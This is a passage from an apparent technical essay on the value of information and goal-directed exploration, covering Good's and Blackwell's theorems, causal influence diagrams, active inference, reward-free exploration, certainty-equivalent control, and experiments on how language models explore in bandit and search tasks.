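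By Lindley's measure, testing either lever with u = 2 is worth 0.80 nats. This treats the pair of gains as the unknown quantity and counts a nat about one gain as much as a nat about the other. For someone curious only about b₁, testing the second lever would be worth nothing. Uncertainty can also be measured in many ways. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes a family of measures due to the statistician Morris DeGroot, which includes any concave function of the belief. In every decision problem, the expected cost of the best action given the belief is such a function. For the skipper, it is 9s/(m² + s).

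An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake also has an objective, which specifies what it wants to know about and how it measures uncertainty. This preserves the premise that information is valuable only for what it improves, but makes the premise nearly true by definition. The premise still excludes some agents, such as one that gathers information out of fixed habit, without regard to the expected results.

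### When information is free

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. The same reasoning applies to the skipper. Suppose she would give command w₀ without a reading. With a reading, she could still give w₀ whatever it shows, and her expected cost would not change. If she instead gives the best command for each reading, her expected cost after each reading is no higher than with w₀, so the average is no higher either. It is strictly lower if, for some possible reading, another command is better than w₀.

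Others found this result before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, writes that Frank Ramsey anticipated it in an unpublished note and that a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson contains a neglected forerunner. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage as well as Good, and extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. For example, the skipper might read the rope gauge in poor light and change her beliefs without being sure what it showed.

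The theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule, and looking at the evidence must not affect how its actions turn out. If a rival sees the skipper testing a lever and sets off for the buoy first, the test has put her at a disadvantage even if it used no fuel. A 2021 blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim clearly false and looks for the assumptions the proof relies on.

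Good's theorem shows why the argument needs the premise about cost. If both tests were free, each skipper could run both as strongly as she liked, and the two would end up with the same knowledge despite their different goals. Even then, the theorem would not require the skipper heading for the centreline to test the second lever, since she would neither gain nor lose by testing it.

Information is rarely free in this strict sense, because a test can take time, carry a risk or prevent another test. If the skipper has time for only one test before the tide turns, her goal determines which to run, even if fuel costs nothing. Accidental learning, as Bar-Shalom and Tse called it, requires nothing extra, but it also depends on the goal. If the skipper is heading for the buoy, she pushes the second lever and sees how far the boat moves, so she learns more about b₂ but nothing about b₁.

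### Experiments that are better for every objective

Sometimes one experiment is better than another whatever the objective. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contrasts two ways of comparing sources of information. One can calculate what each source is worth in a particular decision problem, or look for a ranking that holds in every decision problem.

The statistician David Blackwell studied the second approach in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He called one experiment more informative than another if, for any set of available actions, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. A decision-maker therefore does at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever the objective.

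By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when the second is a noisier version of the first, meaning that someone who had the first result could produce the second by adding randomness, without knowing the truth. A noisier version can't be better, since anyone with the original result could add the noise themselves. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reports that Sherman and Stein had proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction.

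The skipper's tests of a single lever can be ranked in this way. If she multiplies a reading from u = 3 by 2/3, she gets 2b plus noise with variance 4/9. Adding fresh noise with variance 5/9 then gives the same distribution as a reading from u = 2. But adding noise cannot turn a reading of the first lever into a reading of the second, so no ranking of tests of different levers holds for every objective.

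Blackwell's example is a survey about two characteristics. Suppose 10 per cent of a population have an illness and 30 per cent carry a gene. Either the two are unrelated, so 3 per cent have both, or they are linked and 6 per cent have both. A researcher can examine one person, drawn at random from any of four groups.

| Group sampled | What the researcher checks | Chance of "yes" if unrelated | Chance of "yes" if linked |
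|---|---|---|---|
| People with the illness | Do they carry the gene? | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Carriers | Do they have the illness? | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| People without the illness | Do they carry the gene? | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Non-carriers | Do they have the illness? | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Sampling people with the illness is best for every decision that depends on whether illness and carrier status are linked, because the researcher can use the answers to imitate a sample of carriers. Keeping each "yes" with probability 1/3 and otherwise changing it to "no" gives the same chances of a "yes", 0.10 and 0.20, as sampling carriers. Blackwell showed that sampling from the rarest group is always best, including for larger samples.

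Suppose that the ill are unavailable and the researcher must choose between carriers and non-carriers. Blackwell's ordering does not rank these two groups. If the researcher starts out thinking a link is as likely as not, a "yes" from a carrier raises the probability of a link to 0.67 and a "no" lowers it to 0.47. A "yes" from a non-carrier lowers it to 0.36 and a "no" raises it to 0.51. An official who will order a screening programme only if the probability exceeds 0.6 should examine carriers, since only a carrier's "yes" could lead to that decision. An official who is interested in the same link, but will cancel an existing programme only if the probability falls below 0.4, should examine non-carriers.

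With three or more possible states, the ordering ranks even fewer pairs. Blackwell compares an experiment that gives "yes" with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3 with one where the probabilities are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. Neither is better for every objective, although the first looks much more informative and the second is close to a coin toss. Suppose that the decision depends only on whether state 2 is the true one, and that states 1 and 3 are equally likely. In the first experiment, "yes" has probability 1/2 whether or not state 2 is true, so the result is useless. In the second, "yes" has probability 0.50 if state 2 is true and 0.505 if it is not, so the result is very slightly useful. If the 0.52 is changed to 0.51, the second experiment becomes a noisier version of the first, and the first is at least as good for every objective. Blackwell concludes that arbitrarily small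 changes to the probabilities can destroy a ranking.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains why Blackwell's ordering leaves some pairs of experiments unranked. An experiment may fail to distinguish two states that are irrelevant to the decision at hand, but another decision could depend only on that distinction. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) works out which other orderings can, like Blackwell's, be described in terms of both usefulness and noise.

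You's results for Gaussian experiments show that the best design generally depends on the prior when there are several unknown quantities, because one design may be more accurate about one quantity and less accurate about another. With a single unknown, designs can differ only in how noisy they are, so the same design is best whatever the prior.

A single measure of information ranks every pair of experiments. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a valid measure must give zero to an experiment that reveals nothing and must agree with Blackwell's ordering wherever that ordering applies. Mutual information, the expected information gain in nats, meets these conditions, and so do many other measures. These measures can differ on pairs that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked, so choosing one of them is in effect choosing an objective.

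### Testing for value with a diagram

Calculating the value of information requires probabilities and payoffs, but sometimes the structure of a problem is enough to show that an observation cannot help. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to identify such cases. These diagrams have three kinds of node: facts about the world, decisions and utilities (the quantities the agent wants to be high). An arrow shows that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes when it decides.

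To test whether observing a variable X could help with a decision, add an arrow from X to the decision. Then look for a path from X to a utility that the decision can influence, taking the decision itself and the agent's other observations as known. The path need not follow the direction of the arrows, but two rules determine whether it is open:

- A node that passes influence along the path, or that affects both of its neighbours on it, blocks the path if its value is known.
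- A node that both of its neighbours affect blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something further downstream of it, is known.

If every path is blocked, observing X is worthless for any probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. If some path is open, observing X is valuable for at least some of them. Earlier work had shown the first result, and Everitt and colleagues gave what they describe as the first correct proof of the second. The second result means that no test based on the diagram alone could identify more cases where observing X is worthless.

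In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict the grades of new students. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education and therefore their grades. Gender has no influence. The model knows each student's school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. By the test, the school is worth observing but gender is not. Race is not worth observing either, because it affects grades only through the school, which the model already knows. If the university hides the school from the model, race becomes worth observing. So the value of an observation depends on what else the agent knows as well as on its objective.

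In the diagram for the two levers, one path runs from b₁ through the boat's sideways position to the penalty for missing the centreline, and another runs from b₂ through the boat's position along the channel to the penalty for missing the buoy. Each skipper's diagram includes only one of these penalties. For the skipper heading for the centreline, no path connects b₂ to anything she cares about, so b₂ fails the test whatever the numbers are. Changing her goal to the buoy moves the utility node but leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged, so b₂ then passes and b₁ fails.

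This version of the test covers a single decision, and the decision must not affect X. It therefore cannot handle the skipper's whole problem, in which she first chooses a test and then uses the reading to choose a command. In 2000, the statisticians Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed a method for several decisions. It removes an arrow into a decision if the observation is worthless by the test, then checks the remaining arrows again, since removing one can make another observation worthless. They proved that an observation is worthless if its arrow does not survive. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that if an arrow survives, the observation is valuable for some probabilities and payoffs. Their proof covers diagrams in which the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. This is always possible if the agent remembers its past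 decisions and observations.

For the skipper heading for the centreline, the arrow from a reading of the first lever to her command remains, because both the reading and her final cost depend on b₁. The arrow from a reading of the second lever is removed, so testing that lever only burns fuel.

Everitt and colleagues note that diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is. The skipper's diagram is the same whether she is three units from the centreline or already on it, although knowing b₁ is worth 9 in the first case and nothing in the second.

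### Information that serves almost any goal

One objection is that some information is useful for almost any objective. Most skippers would want a good chart and a working compass, wherever they are going. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, whom Everitt and colleagues cite, have written about a related idea, instrumental goals, which are the things an agent pursues because they help it achieve its final goal. If agents with very different final goals share many instrumental ones, and knowledge is among them, they may all learn much the same things.

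The results above partly support this. Where Blackwell's ordering applies, every agent does at least as well with the better experiment. Narrowing the range of goals allows more pairs of experiments to be ranked. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only decisions where a higher action is more valuable in a higher state. An example is choosing a boat's speed by the depth of the water, if deeper water makes a higher speed better. Among experiments that suit such problems, the Lehmann order keeps every ranking in Blackwell's ordering and adds others. How far agents agree about what is worth learning therefore depends on how similar their goals are, and "almost any goal" is too vague to settle it.

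General knowledge also has a clear advantage for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need. Suppose the skipper can test both levers. Testing each with u = √2 uses a total of 2 units of fuel, the same as testing one with u = 2. The table compares these two options when she knows her destination in advance and when she learns it only after casting off, with both destinations equally likely.

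| Test | Information gained | Total cost, destination known | Total cost, destination unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lever only (or either one, if unknown), u = 2 | 0.80 nats | 5.94 | 8.47 |
| Both levers, u = √2 each | 1.10 nats | 6.91 | 6.91 |

If she doesn't know where she is going, testing both levers is better. An agent that expects many different tasks has a similar reason to learn widely. But if she knows her destination, she does better with the narrower test, even though it gives her less information. Testing both levers is useful for both goals but isn't the best test for either. Agents with limited resources have to choose between learning what is useful for every goal and learning more about what matters for their own, so the existence of generally useful information does not determine what they probe.

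It doesn't determine the amount either. Suppose three skippers all need the first lever and differ only in how far they are from the centreline.

| Distance from the centreline | Best test | Variance of b₁ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1 |
| 3 | u = 1.7 | 0.26 |
| 10 | u = 4.5 | 0.05 |

A small test lowers the expected final cost by about the squared distance times u² and uses 0.5u² of fuel, so it is worth making only if the squared distance is more than 0.5. The three skippers need to know about the same lever and rank the possible tests by informativeness in the same way, but the first should learn nothing about the lever and the third should learn a great deal.

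A smaller penalty for testing would reduce this difference, since all three would then learn b₁ more accurately. It would not have the same effect on the skippers who need different levers, because the skipper heading for the centreline has no reason to test the second lever, however small the penalty. Her variance for b₂ stays at 1 unless she learns about it by accident.

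## Exploring without a particular goal, and what it costs

The skipper who tested both levers before learning her destination was exploring without a particular goal. Her expected cost was 6.91, compared with 5.94 for a skipper who knew the destination. The difference is modest with two levers, but it grows with the number of things that might turn out to matter.

### Information gain as an objective

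One way to detach exploration from the goal is to reward information as such. Active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act that engineers also use to design artificial agents, combines this reward with one for reaching preferred outcomes. The agent chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy G, which Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017), in *The graphical brain*, split into two parts:

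G(π) = −E[ln q(x|y, π) − ln q(x|π)] − E[ln p(y)]

Here q stands for the agent's predictions under the plan, and p(y) is a probability distribution over observations that expresses the agent's preferences. A skipper who wants her receiver to show 0 gives a high probability to readings near 0. The first expectation is the information she expects to gain about x, in nats. The second is high when she expects readings she prefers. Both have a minus sign, so G is low when their sum is high.

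The designer still has to choose the width of p, which determines how much steering error a nat is worth. If the preferred readings have variance s, an expected miss of d adds d²/(2s) to G. One nat therefore makes up for a miss of about 2.4 units when s = 3, but only 1 unit when s = 0.5. The lever problem didn't require this choice, because the value of a reading followed from the final cost. According to *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), theorists constructed G explicitly to elicit information-seeking, and G lacks the general form of the variational free energy, which the theory uses for perception.

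For the boat with the ordinary receiver, the information term does not affect the plan. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved this for linear dynamics, linear readings and Gaussian noise. If commands only add to the position, the information gain is ½ ln(1 + predicted Σ/N), which is the same wherever the boat goes. In their simulation with a two-part state, a command that shifted both parts by 1 gave the same information gain as one that shifted both by 10. The gain changed only when they gave the command more random scatter.

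A command can also select F, the factor that carries the state forward, and then the gain does vary. Koudahl and colleagues tried factors from 0.1 to 100, with the prior variance and both noise variances set to 1. The arithmetic for one part of the state is as follows.

| F | Predicted variance | Information gain, in nats | Variance after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
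| 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 101 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10,001 | 4.61 | 1.00 |

An agent that only maximises information gain picks F = 100. It gains the most because it first makes its own position almost unpredictable, but it ends up knowing that position half as well as if it had picked F = 0.1. An agent that minimises the remaining variance picks F = 0.1. Even an explorer without a destination needs a measure of knowledge, and the choice of measure can determine where it goes.

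Koudahl and colleagues then considered the whole of G. Write h(y) for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the predicted readings, h(y|x) for what remains of it once the state is known, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted readings are from the preferred ones. The information gain is h(y) − h(y|x), and the preference part of G is D + h(y). Adding them up gives

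G = −[h(y) − h(y|x)] + [D + h(y)] = D + h(y|x)

With fixed receiver noise, h(y|x) is ½ ln(2πeN) whatever the agent does, so the agent's only remaining objective is to bring the predicted readings close to the preferred ones. Control theorists call this KL control. Koudahl and colleagues conclude that such agents have no exploratory drive under any circumstances.

For commands that select F, this conclusion depends on how one separates curiosity from goal-seeking. The information gain still varies, as the table shows, but the preference part penalizes the same spread of readings that the information part rewards, so the agent aims for readings about as spread out as the preferred ones. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* (2020) describes exploration and exploitation as overlapping because both contain the entropy of the predicted readings.

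Corva identifies the collapse with certainty equivalence, which control theorists had linked to the dual effect almost fifty years earlier. The information term matters again when the receiver's noise depends on position, as in Corva's theorem.

Even then, someone has to decide what x stands for. If x is the pair of lever gains, an agent that values all information equally has no reason to prefer either test, and counting only information about b₁ would amount to choosing the centreline as its goal. The controller in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* has such a choice built in. It searches for a vehicle's most economical cruising speed by keeping several estimates of the unknown environment and calculating the best speed under each. It counts only the spread of those speeds as uncertainty, so estimates that differ about the road but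 give the same best speed add no uncertainty.

### Collecting data for any reward

A skipper who doesn't know her destination could instead try to learn enough for every possible one. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) made this a two-phase problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. In the first phase, the agent runs K episodes and sees which states it reaches, but no rewards. In the second, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and must compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Whoever chooses the reward function may look at the data first and pick the one that is hardest for the agent.

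Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes compare like this:

- With a reward known in advance, the agent needs about SAH²/ε².
- For every reward at once, any method needs at least about S²AH²/ε².
- The algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose needs about H⁵S²A/ε², plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

Preparing for every reward therefore takes at least S times as much data. With 100 states, that is a hundred times as much.

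The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. Suppose the skipper stands at a junction of A channels, and each channel carries her to one of S harbours with nearly equal chances. If she knows what every harbour pays, she only needs to estimate the average payment for each channel, which takes about 1/ε² trips per channel. If she will learn the payments later, and they could be anything, she needs to estimate the chance of reaching each harbour, which takes about S/ε² trips per channel. Jin and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove the lower bound.

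Exploring without a particular goal starts to make sense when an agent has about as many goals as there are states, because exploring afresh for each of S different rewards would also take about S × SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues left open whether less data would be enough for a short list of rewards that someone fixes in advance but hides from the agent.

The algorithm explores by creating its own goals. For each state and each step, it defines a reward that the agent earns only by being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs policies picked at random from this set and records the transitions. It ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because rewards are at most 1 and such states can add very little to the expected total reward.

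*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the invented rewards and directly tries to reduce the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases to environments that a fixed number of features, d, can describe. For an algorithm in this setting, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* cites a bound of order d³H⁶/ε², which does not depend on the number of states.

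Both versions need the environment described by states or features before exploration starts, so "any reward" means any reward that those states or features can express. If a skipper's states record her position but not the water temperature, she cannot later serve an owner who pays for warm water.

### Exploring for one task

The same price appears in linear control problems. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, study a learner that doesn't know how its system responds. It gives commands for T steps, with a limit on their average squared size, and then has to propose a decision such as a steering rule. Only the quality of the decision counts, and the exploration itself is free of charge. For large T, the extra cost of an imperfect decision is approximately proportional to Φ/T, where

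Φ = tr(MΓ⁻¹)

The matrix Γ measures how strongly the commands have excited each part of the system. The matrix M measures how much an error in each parameter would raise the final cost, and the objective enters only through M.

For two levers with unrelated gains, the formula becomes

Φ = m₁/p₁ + m₂/p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the exploration effort that each lever receives. Suppose an error in the first gain is nine times as harmful as one in the second, so that m₁ = 9 and m₂ = 1. Equal shares give Φ = 20. The best split puts three quarters of the effort into the first lever, which gives 12 + 4 = 16. If there were ten levers and only one mattered, equal shares would give ten times the Φ of a learner that put nearly everything into that one.

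Wagenmaker and colleagues prove results of this kind for linear-quadratic control. In one example, the state has many components that behave alike, but deviations in one of them are penalized more heavily. Exploration that aims to identify the whole system does worse than task-optimal exploration by a factor equal to the number of components.

In another example, the penalties are the same for every component but the dynamics differ. One component keeps most of its value from step to step, while the others lose theirs at once. The persistent component is easy to excite, so a general-purpose explorer spends most of its effort on the others. But deviations build up in the persistent component and account for most of the later penalty, so the best plan for the task spends most of its effort there. As that component's persistence approaches 1, the general-purpose explorer falls behind the best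 plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

The best exploration plan depends on the system that the learner is trying to identify, so one algorithm works in stages. It starts with random commands, estimates the system, and chooses the commands that would be most useful for the task if the estimate were correct. It applies these for twice as long as the previous stage, then estimates again. Over long enough runs, the result is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best that any exploration can achieve.

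Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that, once the data are collected, the learner can fit the system by least squares, without considering the task, and then choose the decision that would be best if the fit were exact. No other way of using the same data improves on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In these problems, then, the learner needs to consider the objective when choosing experiments but loses little by ignoring it during estimation.

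### When crude separation is nearly free

If the learner's estimates are already good, certainty equivalence also works well when its mistakes add to the control cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes a controller that estimates F and G from data and then acts as though the estimates were exact. If both estimates are within ε of the true values, and ε is small enough, the average cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². For an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which guards against estimation errors, the bound on this excess was proportional to ε.

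The square arises because the cost is shaped like a parabola, so a small departure from the best control gain barely raises it. Suppose the skipper sees her position exactly and knows that F = 1, but has to estimate G, whose true value is 1. If the other parameters are also 1, steering by her estimate on a long trip gives the following results.

| Estimate of G | Control gain | Average cost per minute | Excess over the optimum |
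|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.591 | 1.620 | 0.14% |
| 1.2 | 0.566 | 1.627 | 0.54% |
| 1.4 | 0.521 | 1.650 | 2.0% |

Each time the error doubles, the loss rises nearly fourfold.

This makes simple random exploration effective. Suppose the skipper adds noise with variance σ² to her commands over a trip of T minutes. Leaving out constants, the noise costs her Tσ² in total. It also reveals the system, with an estimation error of about 1/(σ√T). Squaring this gives a loss of 1/(σ²T) per minute, or 1/σ² over the trip. The total is

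1/σ² + Tσ²

which is smallest at σ² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. This total is her regret, the amount by which her cost exceeds that of a skipper who knew the system from the start. Per minute it is 2/√T, so it shrinks as the trip gets longer. With a loss proportional to ε, as in the guarantee for the robust design, the same calculation gives a regret of order T^(2/3).

Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first noticing that certainty equivalence with random noise achieves a regret of about √T. According to Wagenmaker and colleagues, Simchowitz and Foster settled in 2020 how the lowest achievable regret depends on the horizon T and the size of the system, with the lowest regret also growing as √T. Across this class of problems as a whole, more elaborate probing can therefore improve on random noise only by constant and logarithmic factors. Regret can grow much more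 slowly than √T in special cases, such as those studied in the 2026 paper *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*.

These results concern only the rate in T, so they are compatible with the large gains from task-optimal exploration. In the examples by Wagenmaker and colleagues, every method's loss shrinks as 1/T, but the methods differ by factors that depend on the number of components and their persistence.

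Keeping regret low also limits how much a learner finds out. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a learner whose regret after T steps is of order √T ends up with a controller whose excess cost is at least of order 1/√T, while a learner that explores freely can reach 1/T. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 and 0.0001. The low-regret learner's commands settle close to a fixed multiple of the state, like those of the skipper who always steered by −0.6x and could never tell a and b apart. Further experiments would add more regret than they saved, so the learner has good reason to stop, but it would be poorly prepared for a new objective.

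### Short trips and costly mistakes

The rates describe what happens eventually, which can take a long time. The main theorem of Mania and colleagues requires an error small enough to keep its bound below the variance of the process noise. For the boat in the table, the skipper's value for P has to be within about 0.0009 of the true 1.618. If her errors shrink as 1/√n with n readings, she needs about a million readings. Certainty equivalence does well long before that in the table, and Mania and colleagues write that they preferred concise bounds to tight ones, but a skipper on a short trip cannot rely on the theorem.

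The bound on reward-free exploration has a similar problem. Its second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, is of lower order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. But ignoring logarithms, it is larger than the first term, H⁵S²A/ε², until ε falls below about 1/(S²H²). With 100 states and 10 steps, that means an accuracy of one millionth, when the total reward can be as high as 10. The algorithm may need much less data than the bound allows for, but at ordinary accuracies the full bound is far above the first term, which is usually quoted in its place.

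On short horizons, direct calculation is more informative than the rates, and its results are less favourable to separate design. In two of the seven two-step cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated in 1976, the control cost under certainty equivalence was over a third higher than under the best command.

Large errors are more serious than slow learning. Suppose the true value of G is 0.2 and the skipper's estimate is −0.2. Her error is 0.4, the same as in the last row of the table, where it raised her average cost by 2 per cent. But now she has the direction of the rudder wrong, so she steers away from the line. Her distance from it grows by 18 per cent a minute and is 28 times as large after twenty minutes. If she kept this rule, her average cost would grow without limit. Mania and colleagues show that how small an error must be depends on the system, with no single threshold that works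 for all. They also note that the robust design tolerates larger errors than certainty equivalence does, which makes it the better choice when uncertainty is moderate. Rantzer designed his minimax controllers for problems like this one, in which the controller doesn't know the sign of a command's effect.

The theorems on exploration also assume that experiments are safe. Jin and colleagues let the agent start again after every episode. Wagenmaker and colleagues do not penalize exploration and, in their main results, assume a system that settles down if left alone, which even the boat with F = 1 does not. An agent that has one continuous run near a reef has neither protection. Random commands make it more likely to run aground, which would end its data collection for any later reward function.

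## How a goal shapes what a trained agent comes to know

In the previous sections, engineers wrote down the estimator and the control law, so anyone could check where the objective entered. When an agent learns by trial and error, nobody writes down its estimator, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether its knowledge depends on its goal. Saying that it does could mean three things, which the boat with two levers helps to distinguish.

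The best action can depend on the agent's uncertainty as well as its estimate. Suppose the skipper is three units from the centreline and estimates the first lever's gain as 1. Her best final command is −2.5 if the variance of that estimate is 0.2, and −1.5 if it is 1. Uncertainty also determines whether she should test the lever first. When her estimate is 0 and the variance is 1, the best test is u = 1.7. If the variance is 0.05 instead, a small test lowers her expected final cost by 0.45u² but uses 0.5u² of fuel, so she shouldn't test at all.

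An agent's goal can affect what data it gathers, and so what it comes to believe. For example, the skippers heading for the centreline and the buoy each tested their own lever and ended up well informed about different gains.

Finally, the estimator itself can depend on the goal, so two agents with the same data can reach different beliefs. Suppose a harbour master tests both levers with u = 2 and gives both skippers the readings, 3 for the first lever and −1 for the second. Bayes' rule gives estimates of 1.2 and −0.4, each with variance 0.2, regardless of where a skipper is heading.

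The dual effect makes testing worthwhile and leads the skippers to gather different data. It doesn't make their estimators differ, because an ideal Bayesian agent updates its belief by the same rule whatever its goal (weak separation). An estimator can depend on the goal only if it is limited or learned.

A small notebook is enough of a limit. Suppose each skipper can write down only one number before she casts off. The table shows what she will know, and her expected loss, for four ways of keeping notes.

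| What she writes down | Variance of b₁ | Variance of b₂ | Expected final cost, centreline | Expected final cost, buoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings (two numbers) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| First lever's reading | 0.2 | 1 | 3.94 | 9 |
| Second lever's reading | 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 3.94 |
| Sum of the readings | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.45 | 6.45 |

A skipper who knows her destination loses nothing by recording only one reading, as long as it is the right one. If two skippers have different destinations, recording the sum of their readings favors neither, but it serves each of them worse than the one reading she needs.

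Learning can have the same effect even when there is plenty of room. If a skipper adjusts how she interprets the readings to lower (b₁w + 3)², her mistakes about b₂ never change that cost, so nothing corrects them.

In principle, an experimenter can test whether two agents disagree because of their data or their estimators by giving both the same logged data. If they still disagree, their estimators differ. Few studies of trained agents run this test.

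### Do language models explore when it pays?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, increasingly work as agents that take many steps to finish a task. Researchers often use a multi-armed bandit to test how these agents explore. The agent chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays off with a fixed but unknown probability, and sees only the result of the option it chose. If one option has paid off once in two tries and another ten times in twenty, their averages are the same, but trying the first again would reveal more.

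The greedy rule always picks the option with the best average so far. This is certainty equivalence for bandits, and after an unlucky start it may never return to the best option. A standard alternative, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average, which makes it an explicit dual method.

In the best-known early test, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave three models a choice of five buttons. One button paid off 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy rule. In more than 60 per cent of its 500-round runs, it chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again.

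Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that hinted that exploring might be useful, asked it to reason in writing, and summarized the history as the number of presses and the average payoff for each button. A Bayesian would need nothing else from the history, so the experimenters had already done the estimation for the model. The same prompt failed without the summary.

A later experiment counts against the explanation that the models could explore but could not keep track of the evidence. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a language model repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. The model was given each agent's record and the number of times it had used that agent. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one agent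 within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse agent. The UCB rule mostly ended up with the better agent.

In this test, though, using the worse agent throughout adds only about five wrong answers in 50. Even a skipper who split the 50 rounds evenly between the agents would see the better one come out ahead only about three times in four, so some wrong choices are unavoidable. The stronger evidence of poor exploration is that the models settled on an agent so early, when the record could hardly favour either one.

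Another way to study the question is to separate directed exploration, where an agent picks an option because it is uncertain about that option, from random exploration. Directed exploration almost directly measures whether actions depend on uncertainty. According to *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), language models explore this way more when they reason before they choose. They reached human levels in a bandit whose payoffs stay fixed, but explored less effectively than people in a harder version with changing payoffs.

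Search problems give a model more chances to make mistakes. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents three in which early success can be misleading. In one, the model explores a tree of hidden rewards with a limited number of queries. Some branches start with high rewards that soon level off, while others start low and climb steadily. The models often picked a branch early and followed it to the end, regardless of its rewards.

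GPT-5 found a reward of 0.58 with 36 queries and 0.77 with 60, on a scale where 1 is the best in the tree. With the same numbers of queries, a short program that picks nodes at random but favors those whose parent had a high reward reached 0.94 and 0.97. Greater general ability didn't guarantee a better result, because Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 0.95 with 60 queries. Reasoning didn't guarantee a better result in this task either, since GPT-5-mini scored 0.67 with 36 queries when it answered directly and 0.53 in its reasoning mode.

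The comparison somewhat favours the simple programs, because the same researchers designed the traps and chose the programs' settings. But a second result from JafariRaviz and colleagues doesn't depend on those programs. They proved that in their tasks an agent that searches optimally cannot gain by dividing its queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result, because a single run could always imitate the separate ones by ignoring what it had already found. Dividing the queries nevertheless improved the language models' results, so their single runs must have been well short of optimal.

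Asking a question, like listening for the tiger, only provides information. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for hidden ships and, on each turn, either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the board. Of GPT-4o's questions, 14.6 per cent were redundant, meaning that the captain could learn nothing new from the answer.

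Grand and colleagues also tried a rule for deciding when to ask. The captain compares the chance that its best shot would hit now with the expected chance after hearing an answer. It asks a question when the second number, multiplied by a discount γ, is larger. Suppose a one-square ship is equally likely to be in any of four squares. A shot now hits with probability 0.25, and a question that rules out two of the squares raises this to 0.5, so the captain asks when γ is above one half. By Good's theorem, a free and truthful answer never lowers the expected chance of a hit. With γ = 1 the captain would therefore ask whenever an answer might improve its aim. A smaller γ makes it ask only when the expected improvement is large enough to justify using a question.

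They combined this rule with similar methods for choosing questions and shots, all of which rely on a sample of possible boards that a program updates by Bayes' rule. With these methods Llama-4-Scout, a relatively weak model, won 82 per cent of its games against humans, compared with 8 per cent without them. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0 to 67 per cent. Keeping an explicit belief outside the language model evidently helped a lot, although these totals don't show how much of the gain came from knowing when to ask. GPT-5 did at least as well as the average human player without these methods.

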